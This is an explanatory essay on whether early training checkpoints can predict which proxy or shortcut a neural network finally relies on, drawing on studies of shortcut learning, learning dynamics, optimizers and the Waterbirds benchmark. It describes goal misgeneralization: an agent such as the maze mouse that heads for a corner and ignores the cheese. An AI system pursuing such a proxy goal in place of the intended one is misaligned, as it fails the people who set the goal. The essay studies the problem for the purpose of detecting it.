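# Early Training Checkpoints as Predictors of the Proxy a Model Finally Learns

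## What an early checkpoint is asked to predict

In machine learning, a *proxy* is a feature or goal that matches the intended one in the training data but may not match it elsewhere. Neural networks often learn proxies. A network that has learned one may seem sound until it meets a case where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour, and by then its developers have usually paid for the full training run. However, developers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and an early checkpoint might already show which proxy the finished network will depend on. How reliable that evidence is depends on how networks change as they learn.

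### Steps, rewards, checkpoints and seeds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, that determine its output for any input. At each *training step*, the network processes a batch of examples, and the training program calculates the *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The size of the adjustments depends on a setting called the *learning rate*, which commonly shrinks towards the end of a run.

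An *agent* here is a network that chooses actions in some environment. After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and the agent learns from this number instead of from correct answers. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. A policy's *regret* is the reward the best possible policy would have collected minus the reward this one collected, so training reduces regret much as it reduces loss.

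A *checkpoint* is data that captures the state of a model's parameters, mainly its weights, during or after training (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*). An engineer can resume training from a checkpoint or test it as if it were the finished model. An *early checkpoint* comes from the first part of the training run whose outcome someone wants to predict. For example, each run of Pythia, a family of language models built for studying training, takes 143,000 steps and leaves 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*).

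Chance also affects every training run. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a different network, sometimes a noticeably different one, so van der Wal and colleagues warn that conclusions from single training runs may be misleading.

### How a proxy gets in

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example that illustrates most of the ideas below. A simulated mouse searches a maze and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. The designer generates many mazes, or levels, and in nearly all of them the cheese is in the top-left corner. The intended goal is "go to the cheese", and "go to the corner" is a proxy that requires the same moves in most levels.

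Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 96 levels out of 100. A mouse that always reaches the corner averages at least 0.96, and a perfect cheese-seeker averages 1. This gap of 0.04 or less is the only pressure training exerts against the proxy, and it would disappear if the cheese were always in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward, and let ε be the largest shortfall from the best possible average reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) at which training still counts as having succeeded. If α ≤ ε, then at least one policy counts as near-optimal in training but pursues the proxy at the expense of the intended goal in an environment where the two diverge more often. The theorem does not establish that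 training will find such a policy.

Training most likely tips towards the proxy because the proxy is easier to learn. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect this: a proxy may use simpler features than the intended goal, or it may be denser, meaning the agent gets feedback on it more often. Trained networks tend to learn and prefer simpler functions, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. The corner is in the same place in every level, so a mouse can reach it without learning what cheese looks like. When the cheese moves, the mouse still navigates the maze competently but goes to the corner, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

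Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and have no goals in any obvious sense, have the same difficulty with features. The *core feature* is the one the designer wants the model to use, and a *shortcut* is a proxy feature that is easier to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars appear only in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and appear only in the other two corners. At least three rules therefore fit the data equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels. Adding any number of pictures of the same kind would not distinguish between the three rules.

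A network can also learn to rely on a shortcut instead of the core feature even when the shortcut is less accurate. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its *availability* (how easily the network can extract it). A feature can be strong in one and weak in the other. The corner is slightly less predictive than the cheese but much more available.

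### Looking early, or paying for a pilot

Unlike the mouse's designer, real designers mostly can't spot the flaw on paper, because a large training set contains far more regularities than anyone has listed. In practice, they need to find a proxy that nobody has named, and to do so before paying for the full run.

One way to predict which proxy a model will finally learn is to stop or pause the run early and examine the checkpoint. This requires little beyond the training steps already run, and the run can continue if nothing looks wrong. The checkpoint has the same seed, data and model size as the final model because it comes from the same run, but it hasn't been through the rest of training.

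The other way is a *pilot run*, a separate and usually cheaper training run made before the main one to see what it would learn. A pilot can run to completion, so it may reveal something that only develops late. But it normally uses another seed, and often a smaller model or less data, so the main run may turn out differently. The cheapest pilots also differ most from the main run. Doing this properly can be expensive. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models mentioned above, estimates that training with 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars in computing, and its team trained one copy of each model instead.

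A checkpoint at step 10,000 differs from a complete 10,000-step pilot, even with identical seeds, because the pilot has finished its learning-rate schedule while the main run is still partway through its own. *EvoLM* (2025), a study of how language models develop in training, cautions against substituting one for the other.

### The conflict test

The ordinary test score will not help the designer much, whichever model they examine. A *conflict test* uses only inputs on which the proxy and the intended feature or goal lead to different answers. For the mouse, these are levels with the cheese well away from the corner. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) call such inputs to classifiers bias-conflicting because they break the misleading correlation that dominates the training data.

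Take two mice and 1,000 levels drawn in the usual proportions, and count as accurate every level in which the mouse reaches the cheese.

| | Cheese in the corner (960 levels) | Cheese elsewhere (40 levels) | All 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes to the corner | 948 (98.75%) | 2 (5%) | 950 (95%) |
| Mouse that goes to the cheese | 912 (95%) | 38 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

Both mice have an ordinary accuracy of 95%, but on the conflict levels the corner-going mouse scores 5% and the other scores 95%. The corner-going mouse does better on the levels that make up most of the test, so a designer who selects models by their average score may well select the wrong one.

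A low conflict score, especially early in training, can mean either that the mouse has learned a proxy or that it has learned nothing yet, since a mouse that bumps into walls also fails to find cheese in the middle of the maze. To tell which, the designer has to record whether the mouse goes straight to the corner or nowhere in particular. The lowest score to expect is not exactly zero, because a mouse that ignores cheese will sometimes run over it on the way to somewhere else.

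The larger limitation is that a conflict test requires someone to guess the proxy first. A designer has to think of the corner before moving the cheese out of it. Random variation helps, but only with features that someone thought to vary. Randomising the size of the stars and moons, for example, makes the pixel-counting rule fail at once. Early checkpoints are appealing in good part because they can suggest which proxy to test. If a half-trained mouse heads for the top left in every level, its designer can suspect the corner and then use a conflict test to confirm it. Even so, several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. "Go to the corner" and "go up and left until a wall stops you" predict identical paths in an open room, so the designer needs a differently shaped maze to distinguish them.

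### What a model contains and what it uses

Conflict tests measure *reliance*, the degree to which a feature determines the model's output. Hermann and colleagues measure it in a classifier by presenting combinations of the shortcut and the core feature, including some in which the two disagree, and comparing how closely the model's decisions follow each. Their score runs from −1, when the core feature alone determines the decisions, to +1, when the shortcut alone does. They then subtract the score of a statistically ideal classifier, because a shortcut that carries real information deserves some weight, especially when the core feature is hard to discern.

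The other way to measure reliance is to alter the feature inside the model and see whether the output changes. This requires finding the feature first, usually with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the feature is *decodable*, meaning that it can be read out of that activity, whether or not the output depends on it. A good deal of reasoning about what networks "know" confuses decodability with reliance.

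A probe can read information from a network even if the network does not use it to choose its outputs. The mouse that goes to the cheese has to keep track of walls and of its own position, so a probe could probably read its distance from the top-left corner easily, but this would not show that the mouse is trying to reach the corner. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could read an object's colour even from the upper layers of untrained image networks, which had not learned to use colour for any task. Similarly, a network that detects disease in chest X-rays may also encode the patient's age, and Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, stress that this alone does not mean the network bases its diagnoses on age. To test whether it does, they strengthen or weaken the encoding of age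 and check whether the errors change with it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) points out that a probe may also recover little from a part of a network that strongly influences the output. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is absent. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, explains that probes can indicate how extractable a property is, but that finding out whether the model uses it requires intervening on the model.

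### What can become of an early proxy

Suppose the checkpoint has passed every check, and the designer is confident that the mouse relies on the corner at step 2,000. By the end of the run, one of four things may have happened.

The proxy may be *entrenched*, meaning that the fully trained mouse still goes to the corner and fails the conflict test. In that case, the warning from the early checkpoint was correct.

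By the end of training, the mouse may no longer rely on the proxy and may go to the cheese wherever it is, even though a probe can still decode the corner from the mouse's internal activity. A designer who ran only probes, early and late in training, would see no change and wrongly call the proxy entrenched.

The proxy may have been *replaced*, meaning that another rule, either the intended one or a different proxy, now produces the behaviour and the old one has left no known trace. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish this from the previous outcome, so if nobody has probed the finished model, "replaced" describes only its behaviour. Replacement can be gradual, or it can be a *phase change*, a fairly fast switch during training from one stable way of solving the task to another. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026)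 describes such switches in an agent much like the mouse. Phase changes are the main hazard for anyone interpreting an early checkpoint, because learning can appear to have ended before one occurs. Google warns of a "false sense of convergence" when the loss stays flat for many steps and then falls again.

Finally, the early proxy may have been *joined by a new proxy that was absent early*. For example, suppose the cheese tends to lie in a dead end when it isn't in the corner. Early in training, the mouse cannot recognise dead ends, but it might learn to later and finish training with two proxies where the checkpoint showed one. No test of the checkpoint could have found the second proxy, because the mouse had not yet learned it, although someone who knew the training levels might have expected it.

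### Which, when, and for how long

An early checkpoint might predict which proxy the model learns, when that proxy takes over, or whether it lasts. These are separate questions that call for different evidence.

A single checkpoint can show which proxy the model relies on at that point in training, provided the model is competent enough for its failures to be informative. Finding when that proxy took over requires a series of checkpoints and a stated threshold. The *onset* of a behaviour is the training step at which it first passes a given frequency, such as the mouse choosing the corner over visible cheese in half of the conflict levels. Onset can be located only to within the gap between saved checkpoints, which in the Pythia schedule is a few steps at the very beginning and a thousand later on.

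An early checkpoint can't show whether the proxy will last. It can at most support a forecast, which also needs something else to rest on, such as the record of similar runs or a theory of what makes a solution stable. A pilot run trained to completion does show whether the proxy lasted, but only for that run. With another seed, the mouse might learn to go to the same corner and stop doing so at a different step, or never. How much this matters depends on what the designer plans to do. A designer who wants a reason to scatter the cheese more widely before continuing only needs to know which proxy has appeared, but one who plans to test the mouse at step 2,000 and not again is assuming that nothing will change afterwards.

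## Image classifiers that learn a linear rule first and keep it

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) made an early case for predicting a network's final behaviour from its first training steps in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. They followed classifiers from random starting weights until they fitted every training example. A very simple model could account for nearly all of the early progress, and the networks kept performing well, to the end of training, on the images that the simple model got right. This is good evidence that networks learn simple rules first, but much weaker evidence that a simple rule found in a checkpoint from the first few passes through the data still decides the finished network's answers.

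### How much of a network a linear rule explains

The simple model was a *linear classifier*, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses a category by whether the total passes a threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their networks on four two-way classification tasks. The first was to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in the standard MNIST collection. Two used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One of these separated animals from objects, and the other separated the first five classes from the last five, an arbitrary split that no linear classifier handles well. The fourth used synthetic data whose labels depended on a linear term plus a sine wave. The team used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, and left out the usual additions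 that might push a network towards simple solutions.

Comparing accuracies would not have been enough, since two classifiers can each be right on 80% of images without being right on the same ones. Let Y be the right answer, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's. The *mutual information* I(F;Y) is the number of bits by which learning F reduces uncertainty about Y, and I(F;Y|L) is the further reduction for someone who already has L. The team defined the *performance correlation* as

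μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

If the network's answer adds nothing to the linear classifier's answer, the last term is zero, and the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance.

If a network and a linear classifier are each right on 80% of a balanced test, each provides 0.28 bits of information about the labels. If they always give the same answer, μ is also 0.28. If their errors are independent, the network adds 0.18 bits to what the linear classifier provides, and μ drops to about 0.10. That is still a third of the network's performance, because two classifiers that are mostly correct will often agree. A reported μ has to exceed this level to show more than coincidental agreement.

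The study's first claim is that a network's early gains come almost entirely from learning something a linear classifier can express. The team ended the "first phase" of training at the step where the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. On the first-five-against-last-five task, the linear classifier explained 0.80 of the network's performance at that step, while a random classifier of equal accuracy explained 0.31. The second claim is that the network keeps what it learned in this phase. The study uses μ for the amount of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. After the first phase, μ levelled off near I(L;Y), the linear classifier's own performance, and stayed there even as the network went on to fit all of its training images.

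How the team chose the linear classifier matters for prediction. Three of the tasks have a single best linear classifier, which anyone could fit before training the network. Fitting it would have taken very little compute and made the early checkpoint unnecessary. On the first-five-against-last-five task, several linear classifiers do equally well, and the one a network approximates may depend on its starting weights. For that task, the team searched for the linear classifier that best fitted the network at the end of the first phase, so the figure of 0.80 describes a rule recovered from a checkpoint.

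They also looked for later stages by training an 18-layer network on the same task to over 90% accuracy and replacing the linear classifier with small convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each small network explained the large one's performance at first and then levelled off, the shallower ones sooner. The stages were less distinct than the linear one, but the six-layer network still explained 0.72 at the end of its phase, against 0.40 for a random classifier of equal accuracy. Because the team had trained the small networks on the finished network's answers, the team could identify the stages in hindsight, which is easier than predicting the next stage from a checkpoint.

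Nakkiran and colleagues were careful about what they had found. A linear classifier can agree with a network on nearly all real images while the boundary the network draws between the categories is very complicated. They also left open why linear learning comes first and which measure of complexity grows during training. (One later candidate is the local learning coefficient, which comes from the shape of the loss around a solution.)

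### Why strong patterns come first

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) had already partly explained why, by working out the full course of training for a *deep linear network*, whose layers only multiply and add. Such a network can express only what a single layer can, but it learns differently because the weights of successive layers multiply one another.

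The solution starts by splitting the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into separate patterns. In a data set about living things, the strongest pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish. Each pattern has a strength s, and the network's version of it has a size u, which should end up equal to s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights keep the patterns from interfering with one another, each u follows its own equation:

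τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a time constant, the inverse of the learning rate. The factor s − u is the remaining error. The factor u is there because each layer's weights can grow only as fast as the other layer's weights pass the error back to them, so a pattern that the network barely represents also grows very slowly. Starting from a small value u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

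This curve is S-shaped. At first u changes little for a long time, then it rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half of s at time (τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1), so the model learns stronger patterns sooner, in a time roughly inversely proportional to their strength.

Suppose two patterns have s = 4 and s = 1, and both start at u₀ = 0.001. They reach half strength at about 1.04τ and 3.45τ, respectively.

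| Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 43% | 0.7% | 37% |
| 2τ | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% | 3% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% | 0.4% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 0.01% |

A checkpoint saved at 2τ has learned the strong pattern in full and almost nothing of the weak one. The loss has fallen by 95%, so an engineer watching only the loss would think training was nearly done. If the weak pattern distinguishes the intended feature from the proxy, the checkpoint will fail a conflict test that the final network may pass.

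In this idealised case, the engineer could have predicted the change before training by calculating each pattern's strength from the training data. The engineer could also have estimated the weak pattern's strength from two checkpoints. A small pattern of strength s grows as e^(2st/τ), and the weak pattern grows about sevenfold between τ and 2τ, which implies a strength of 0.98, close to the true value of 1. Both methods require knowing which patterns to measure. A standard calculation gives the list for a linear network, but nobody has such a list for a modern image classifier.

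In the formula, each u rises to s and stays there, so the network keeps earlier patterns as it learns later ones. A network needs enough hidden units to learn the later patterns, and one with a single hidden unit would learn only the strong pattern, however long it trained. Saxe and colleagues found that the curves also approximated learning in a linear network with small random starting weights, and even in a nonlinear network on the same task, though they expected the second match to depend on the problem. A pattern's strength here depends only on correlations in the training data, so a shortcut that is prominent in nearly every image is a strong pattern, whatever the designer intended.

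### Stages in nonlinear networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the explanation to networks with nonlinear layers. A *saddle* is a setting of the weights where the loss is level in every direction but can still fall from there, like the top of a mountain pass. The paper proves that every point where training a narrow network would come to rest has a counterpart in any wider network of the same type. A network with a hundred units can therefore stay for a while at a point where it computes only what one unit could. When training starts near such points, the loss is flat at first. It then drops quickly as the network moves toward the next saddle, behaving as if it had one more unit. In this account, a simple solution is one that needs few units, whether these are neurons, image filters or the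 attention heads of a language model.

In linear networks, the unequal strengths just described in the data separate the learning stages. In some other networks, including a simplified attention layer, differences in the starting weights separate them. Each unit in these networks grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, so small initial differences become large. If two units begin at 0.010 and 0.008, the second is only at about 0.04 when the first reaches 1. Adding units narrows the gaps between their starting values, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that more attention heads shortened the plateaus, while more neurons in a linear network hardly changed them. A small pilot model might therefore stay for a long time at a stage that the full-sized model passes through quickly.

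The staged account of learning has limits. With large random starting weights, the loss tends to fall smoothly, without plateaus. A linear network learns patterns of equal strength at the same time. Networks that use the S-shaped tanh function start with simple solutions but do not necessarily pass near the later saddles. The analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks. For deep ReLU networks, whose units output zero when their total input is negative, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proves a bias towards simple solutions only for the fastest way out of the first saddle and conjectures the rest. The Harvard networks started from weights of ordinary size, but Zhang and colleagues found that networks with moderately small starting weights learn in roughly the same order, with fainter plateaus. The theory therefore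 probably applies to the Harvard results in outline, though not in detail.

A rule can be short to describe without being simple for a network to learn. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) analyses sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of a few specific inputs are negative. A handful of units can express the rule once someone knows which inputs matter. Finding those inputs takes a far more varied set of units or much more precise feedback, because the gradient carries very little information about them. Ranking candidate proxies by length of description, shortest first, would put this rule near the top, even though a network may well learn it last.

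The very earliest checkpoint is also not the best place to look for the simple rule. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, trained networks from very small weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and saw accuracy climb, collapse and recover much later. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, even if all the scores are tiny. In a linear network, all the patterns at first contribute to the ordering of the scores, and together they can get most answers right. Then the strongest pattern outgrows the others and determines the answers by itself, and accuracy falls until the weaker patterns catch up. For one synthetic task, Gusev and colleagues proved that, in the limit of vanishing starting weights, accuracy rises to 100%, falls to 0, then returns to 100% and stays there.

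The loss is the warning sign in this case. The early rise happens while the loss has barely moved, and the low point comes at about the time the loss starts to fall noticeably. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the stages, since Gusev and colleagues show snapshots from a single run with the same 60% accuracy but quite different patterns of scores. The effect weakens or disappears with larger starting weights.

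### A different optimizer, a different order

Everything so far assumes gradient descent, but large models generally use other *optimizers*, the rules that turn the slope of the loss into changes in the weights. One of them, Muon, has spread quickly because it trains fast, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 model. Muon rescales each update so that it is about the same size in all its directions, whereas gradient descent changes the weights most along the directions with the steepest slope.

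*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that gradient descent in a deep linear network needs time proportional to 1/s to learn a pattern of strength s. A simplified version of Muon instead learns all patterns at the same speed and finishes each after a time proportional to √s. With the strengths of 4 and 1 used above, Muon finishes the weak pattern in half the time it takes to finish the strong one. At no point during training does the network contain one pattern without the other, so an early checkpoint would contain some of both.

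They then ran a conflict test throughout training. Each MNIST training image had a single bright pixel whose position also identified the digit, and the conflict images paired a digit with the pixel for a different one. With identical training data, the final network followed the digit more often than the pixel under SGD, but the pixel more often under Muon. With SGD, accuracy on images without the pixel stayed close to ordinary accuracy until it peaked, then the two diverged as the network began to use the pixel. A checkpoint from before that point would have shown the core feature and no sign of the shortcut. With Muon, the two accuracies diverged earlier.

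The ranking reversed when Dragutinović and colleagues brightened the pixel, so SGD isn't always the safer choice. The brighter pixel made the shortcut the stronger pattern, and SGD concentrated on it. Muon did better because it was learning the digit at the same time as the shortcut.

Adam, for years the default optimizer for large networks, also departs from gradient descent's order of learning a linear rule first. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a red patch on images of the digit 0 and a green one on images of 1 and 2, trained a two-layer network to tell the two groups apart, and then swapped the colours. On the swapped images, the SGD network was right 66.6% of the time and agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of answers, while the Adam network was right 86% of the time and agreed with the linear model on 84%. The SGD network, which was closer to linear,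 therefore relied more on the patch.

Those figures also show that a linear rule is not necessarily a shortcut. A rule that used only the patch would get every swapped image wrong. The linear model disagreed with the SGD network on only 4.5% of images, so its accuracy must lie between about 62% and 71%. It therefore used the digits too. An engineer who finds a linear rule in an early checkpoint still has to find out which features the rule uses. A pilot run with SGD is also poor evidence about a main run with Muon or Adam, even if nothing else differs.

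### Retained is not the same as relied on

The Harvard study's second claim, that networks keep the linear rule, would be useful to a forecaster, but it rests on performance correlation, which doesn't measure reliance on a rule. Performance correlation is symmetric in F and L, so μ(F;L) also equals I(L;Y) − I(L;Y|F). If the finished network is always right, its answer leaves no uncertainty about Y, so the last term is zero and μ equals I(L;Y), whatever rule the network uses. The Harvard curves flattened out at this same level.

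A network might first learn a linear rule that classifies animal photographs by background with 90% accuracy, then drop it completely and classify perfectly by the animal's shape. Its performance correlation (μ) with the background rule would be the maximum possible. If the network were only 95% accurate, with errors unrelated to those of the background rule, μ would still be 78% of the maximum. A plateau in μ is therefore good evidence that the network still gets right what the linear classifier gets right, as Nakkiran and colleagues claim, but poor evidence about how it does so.

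Their results suggest that the final network often does not follow the linear rule. The 18-layer network reached over 90% accuracy on a task with no accurate linear classifier, so it must have correctly classified many images that the linear rule got wrong. If a shortcut hardly ever failed, few ordinary test images would show whether the network still followed it.

Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier trained on artificial data can keep a simple rule while memorising the exceptions to it. In their data, one input matches the label in all but a share p of examples, and each training example also has a unique mark that the classifier could memorise. If training starts not too far from the simple rule, SGD eventually fits every training example, including the exceptions, but accuracy on new data still approaches 1 − p, or 90% when p is 0.1. The only alternative to the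 simple rule in this setting is noise, so the theorem doesn't cover a second feature that is harder to learn but more reliable, as a core feature usually is compared with a shortcut.

Vasudeva and colleagues tested that competition with images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it 95% of the time, so using the photograph would have been more accurate. They divided a balanced test set into four groups, one for each combination of digit and vehicle, and scored each network by its accuracy on its worst group. The network trained with SGD scored 0.8%, because the digit and vehicle disagreed in that group and it followed the digit nearly every time. Retraining only its last layer on balanced data raised the score to 71%, so the network had encoded the vehicle well enough to classify by it, but its original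 last layer had made little use of it. The network trained with Adam also mostly followed the digit in its worst group, scoring 14%, and retraining its last layer raised that to 85%.

This looks like an entrenched shortcut. It conflicts with the most hopeful reading of the Harvard results, in which training keeps adding complexity until the network uses the better feature. Vasudeva and colleagues point to the same tension in a 2020 study by Shah and colleagues, who found that SGD-trained networks still relied on simple features after training converged, even when the complex features were equally or slightly more predictive.

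Late training can even make a network simpler, so a checkpoint from the middle of training may show more features than the finished network uses. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that the influential neurons of a two-layer network with small starting weights cluster early around a few directions. Under an assumption they checked by experiment, they also showed that the bias towards few features grows stronger as the loss approaches zero, for one family of data sets that no linear classifier can separate. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new kinds of data than those of the finished network, and their experiments on paired digits and photographs support this.

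The Harvard team could have answered the question for their own networks by running a conflict test on every checkpoint, using images altered to change the linear classifier's answer but not the animal or object shown.

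## Background shortcuts detected in the first epochs

Waterbirds is a dataset for studying shortcuts, made by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another. A classifier has to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so the background is a shortcut and the bird is the core feature. The dataset records each image's background, so researchers can check whether an early checkpoint reveals the shortcut and whether the finished network still relies on it.

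The training set has 4,795 images. The two *majority groups*, in which bird and background agree, are 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The two *minority groups* are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every minority image. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. This is in effect a conflict test, since the worst group is usually a minority group.

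In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) took a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it on these images in the ordinary way. The finished network had an average accuracy of 97.3% but correctly classified only 72.6% of waterbirds on land. A network that used only the background would have misclassified all of them, so this one was using both the background and the bird.

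The background comes first, though. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, separated images of landbirds on land into bird and landscape, and tested a network on each part at intervals during training. Its scores for the landscape settled much sooner than its scores for the bird. They also proved a condition for this in an idealised network. Let α be the share of training images in the majority groups, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. If

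β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

then for some time at the start of training the network leans, on average over its random starting weights, towards the right answer on every majority example and the wrong answer on every minority example. With α = 0.95, the background only has to be 1.11 times as strong as the bird. With α = 0.6 it would have to be five times as strong.

### Collecting an early model's errors

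Early in training, a network's mistakes mark the images on which the shortcut fails. In Just Train Twice (JTT), a method Liu and colleagues introduced, an engineer trains a first network for a limited number of *epochs*, or passes through the training data, and lists every training image it gets wrong. The engineer then trains a second network on data in which each listed image appears many times. For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues stopped the first network after 60 epochs and repeated each listed image 100 times. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell to 93.3%.

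The first network came from a separate run, more like a pilot, whose settings brought out the shortcut. It trained for 60 epochs with a learning rate one hundredth of the ordinary run's and a penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong. Multiplying epochs by learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, and by that measure these 60 epochs equal only about 0.6 of an ordinary one.

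The early network's errors greatly exaggerated how much the finished network would rely on the background, though the comparison is imperfect because the two networks had different settings. The early network misclassified 49 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, which looks like almost complete reliance. The ordinary network, once trained, correctly classified nearly three-quarters of new images of the same kind.

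The list of errors also included many images on which the shortcut gives the right answer. The published rates imply that roughly 53% of its approximately 257 images were waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suspect class imbalance was the cause, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Even so, leaving out the images of waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing each listed image with another from the same group reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images.

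The main difficulty is knowing when to stop training the first network. Worst-group accuracy was high when it trained for 40 to 60 epochs but fell when it trained for much less or much more. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and other settings using a validation set, a separate set of images whose groups they knew. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, lower than with no correction. As few as 119 labelled images were enough to choose well, but labelling images by background requires already suspecting that the background matters. JTT is therefore better evidence that an early model can locate the exceptions to a known shortcut than that it can reveal an unknown one.

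### Clustering an early model's outputs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, examined the early model's outputs instead of its errors. Their method, SPARE, trains a network for an epoch or two, then groups the images within each class, such as waterbirds, by the scores the network gives them. It chooses the number of groups using a standard measure of how well separated they are. SPARE then continues training, sampling images from small groups more often and images from large groups less often. An image's scores can differ from those of the rest of its class even when the network classifies it correctly, so this method can catch exceptions that a list of errors would miss.

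The table shows when each method examined the early model, and worst-group accuracy with ordinary training and after correction.

| Data set and shortcut | JTT: epoch | JTT: worst group | SPARE: epoch | SPARE: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 72.6% → 86.7% | 2 | 62.6% → 91.6% |
| CelebA, hair colour in celebrity photographs (gender) | 1 | 47.2% → 81.1% | 1 | 47.7% → 90.3% |
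| MultiNLI, logical relations between sentences (negation words) | 2 | 67.9% → 72.6% | – | – |
| CivilComments, toxic comments (mentions of demographic groups) | 2 | 57.4% → 69.3% | – | – |
| UrbanCars, city and country cars (scene and nearby object) | – | – | 2 | 28.4% → 76.9% |

The two studies' figures for ordinary training on Waterbirds differ by ten points, so their final scores are not directly comparable. But Yang and colleagues also list JTT scores of 83.1% on Waterbirds and, from an earlier benchmark study, 55.8% on UrbanCars, both well below SPARE's.

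Theorems about a two-layer network support the method. They assume that each input is the sum of a core feature, a shortcut feature and random noise. At first, each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of training steps. The core feature's rate of growth is proportional to its squared magnitude times the share of training examples in its class. The shortcut's rate is proportional to its squared magnitude times a difference: the share of training examples that have the shortcut and belong to the class, minus the share that have it and belong to the other class.

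Suppose 475 of 500 waterbirds and 25 of 500 landbirds are on water. The bird's share is 0.50, and the background's is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45. The background therefore contributes more to the output than the bird does if its squared magnitude is more than 1.11 times the bird's. This is the same threshold as in Fazla and Hashemi's theorem, with strength measured as squared magnitude. The background also moves the scores of waterbirds on land towards "landbird" and away from those of the other waterbirds.

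A second theorem gives a condition under which the early output depends almost wholly on the shortcut. Let R be a feature's noise-to-signal ratio, meaning the spread of the noise in that feature divided by the feature's magnitude. The theorem applies at the point where the network has finished learning what a linear model could learn and is about to learn more complicated functions. For majority examples, the core feature's contribution to the output is then at most

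√2 · R_s / R_c,

plus terms that become negligible in large problems, where R_s is the shortcut's ratio and R_c the core feature's. The right answers are +1 and −1. If the background's ratio is 0.05 and the bird's is 0.5, the bird contributes at most 0.14. If the ratios are equal, the bound is 1.41 and rules out very little.

The theorem assumes that the minority groups make up a vanishing share of a large data set, which is stricter than the 5% in Waterbirds. It also describes only one moment early in training, so it doesn't prove that the shortcut's contribution will last. Yang and colleagues argue separately, and plausibly, that it will, because the network can reduce its loss on the majority to almost nothing with the shortcut alone and later fit the few exceptions individually.

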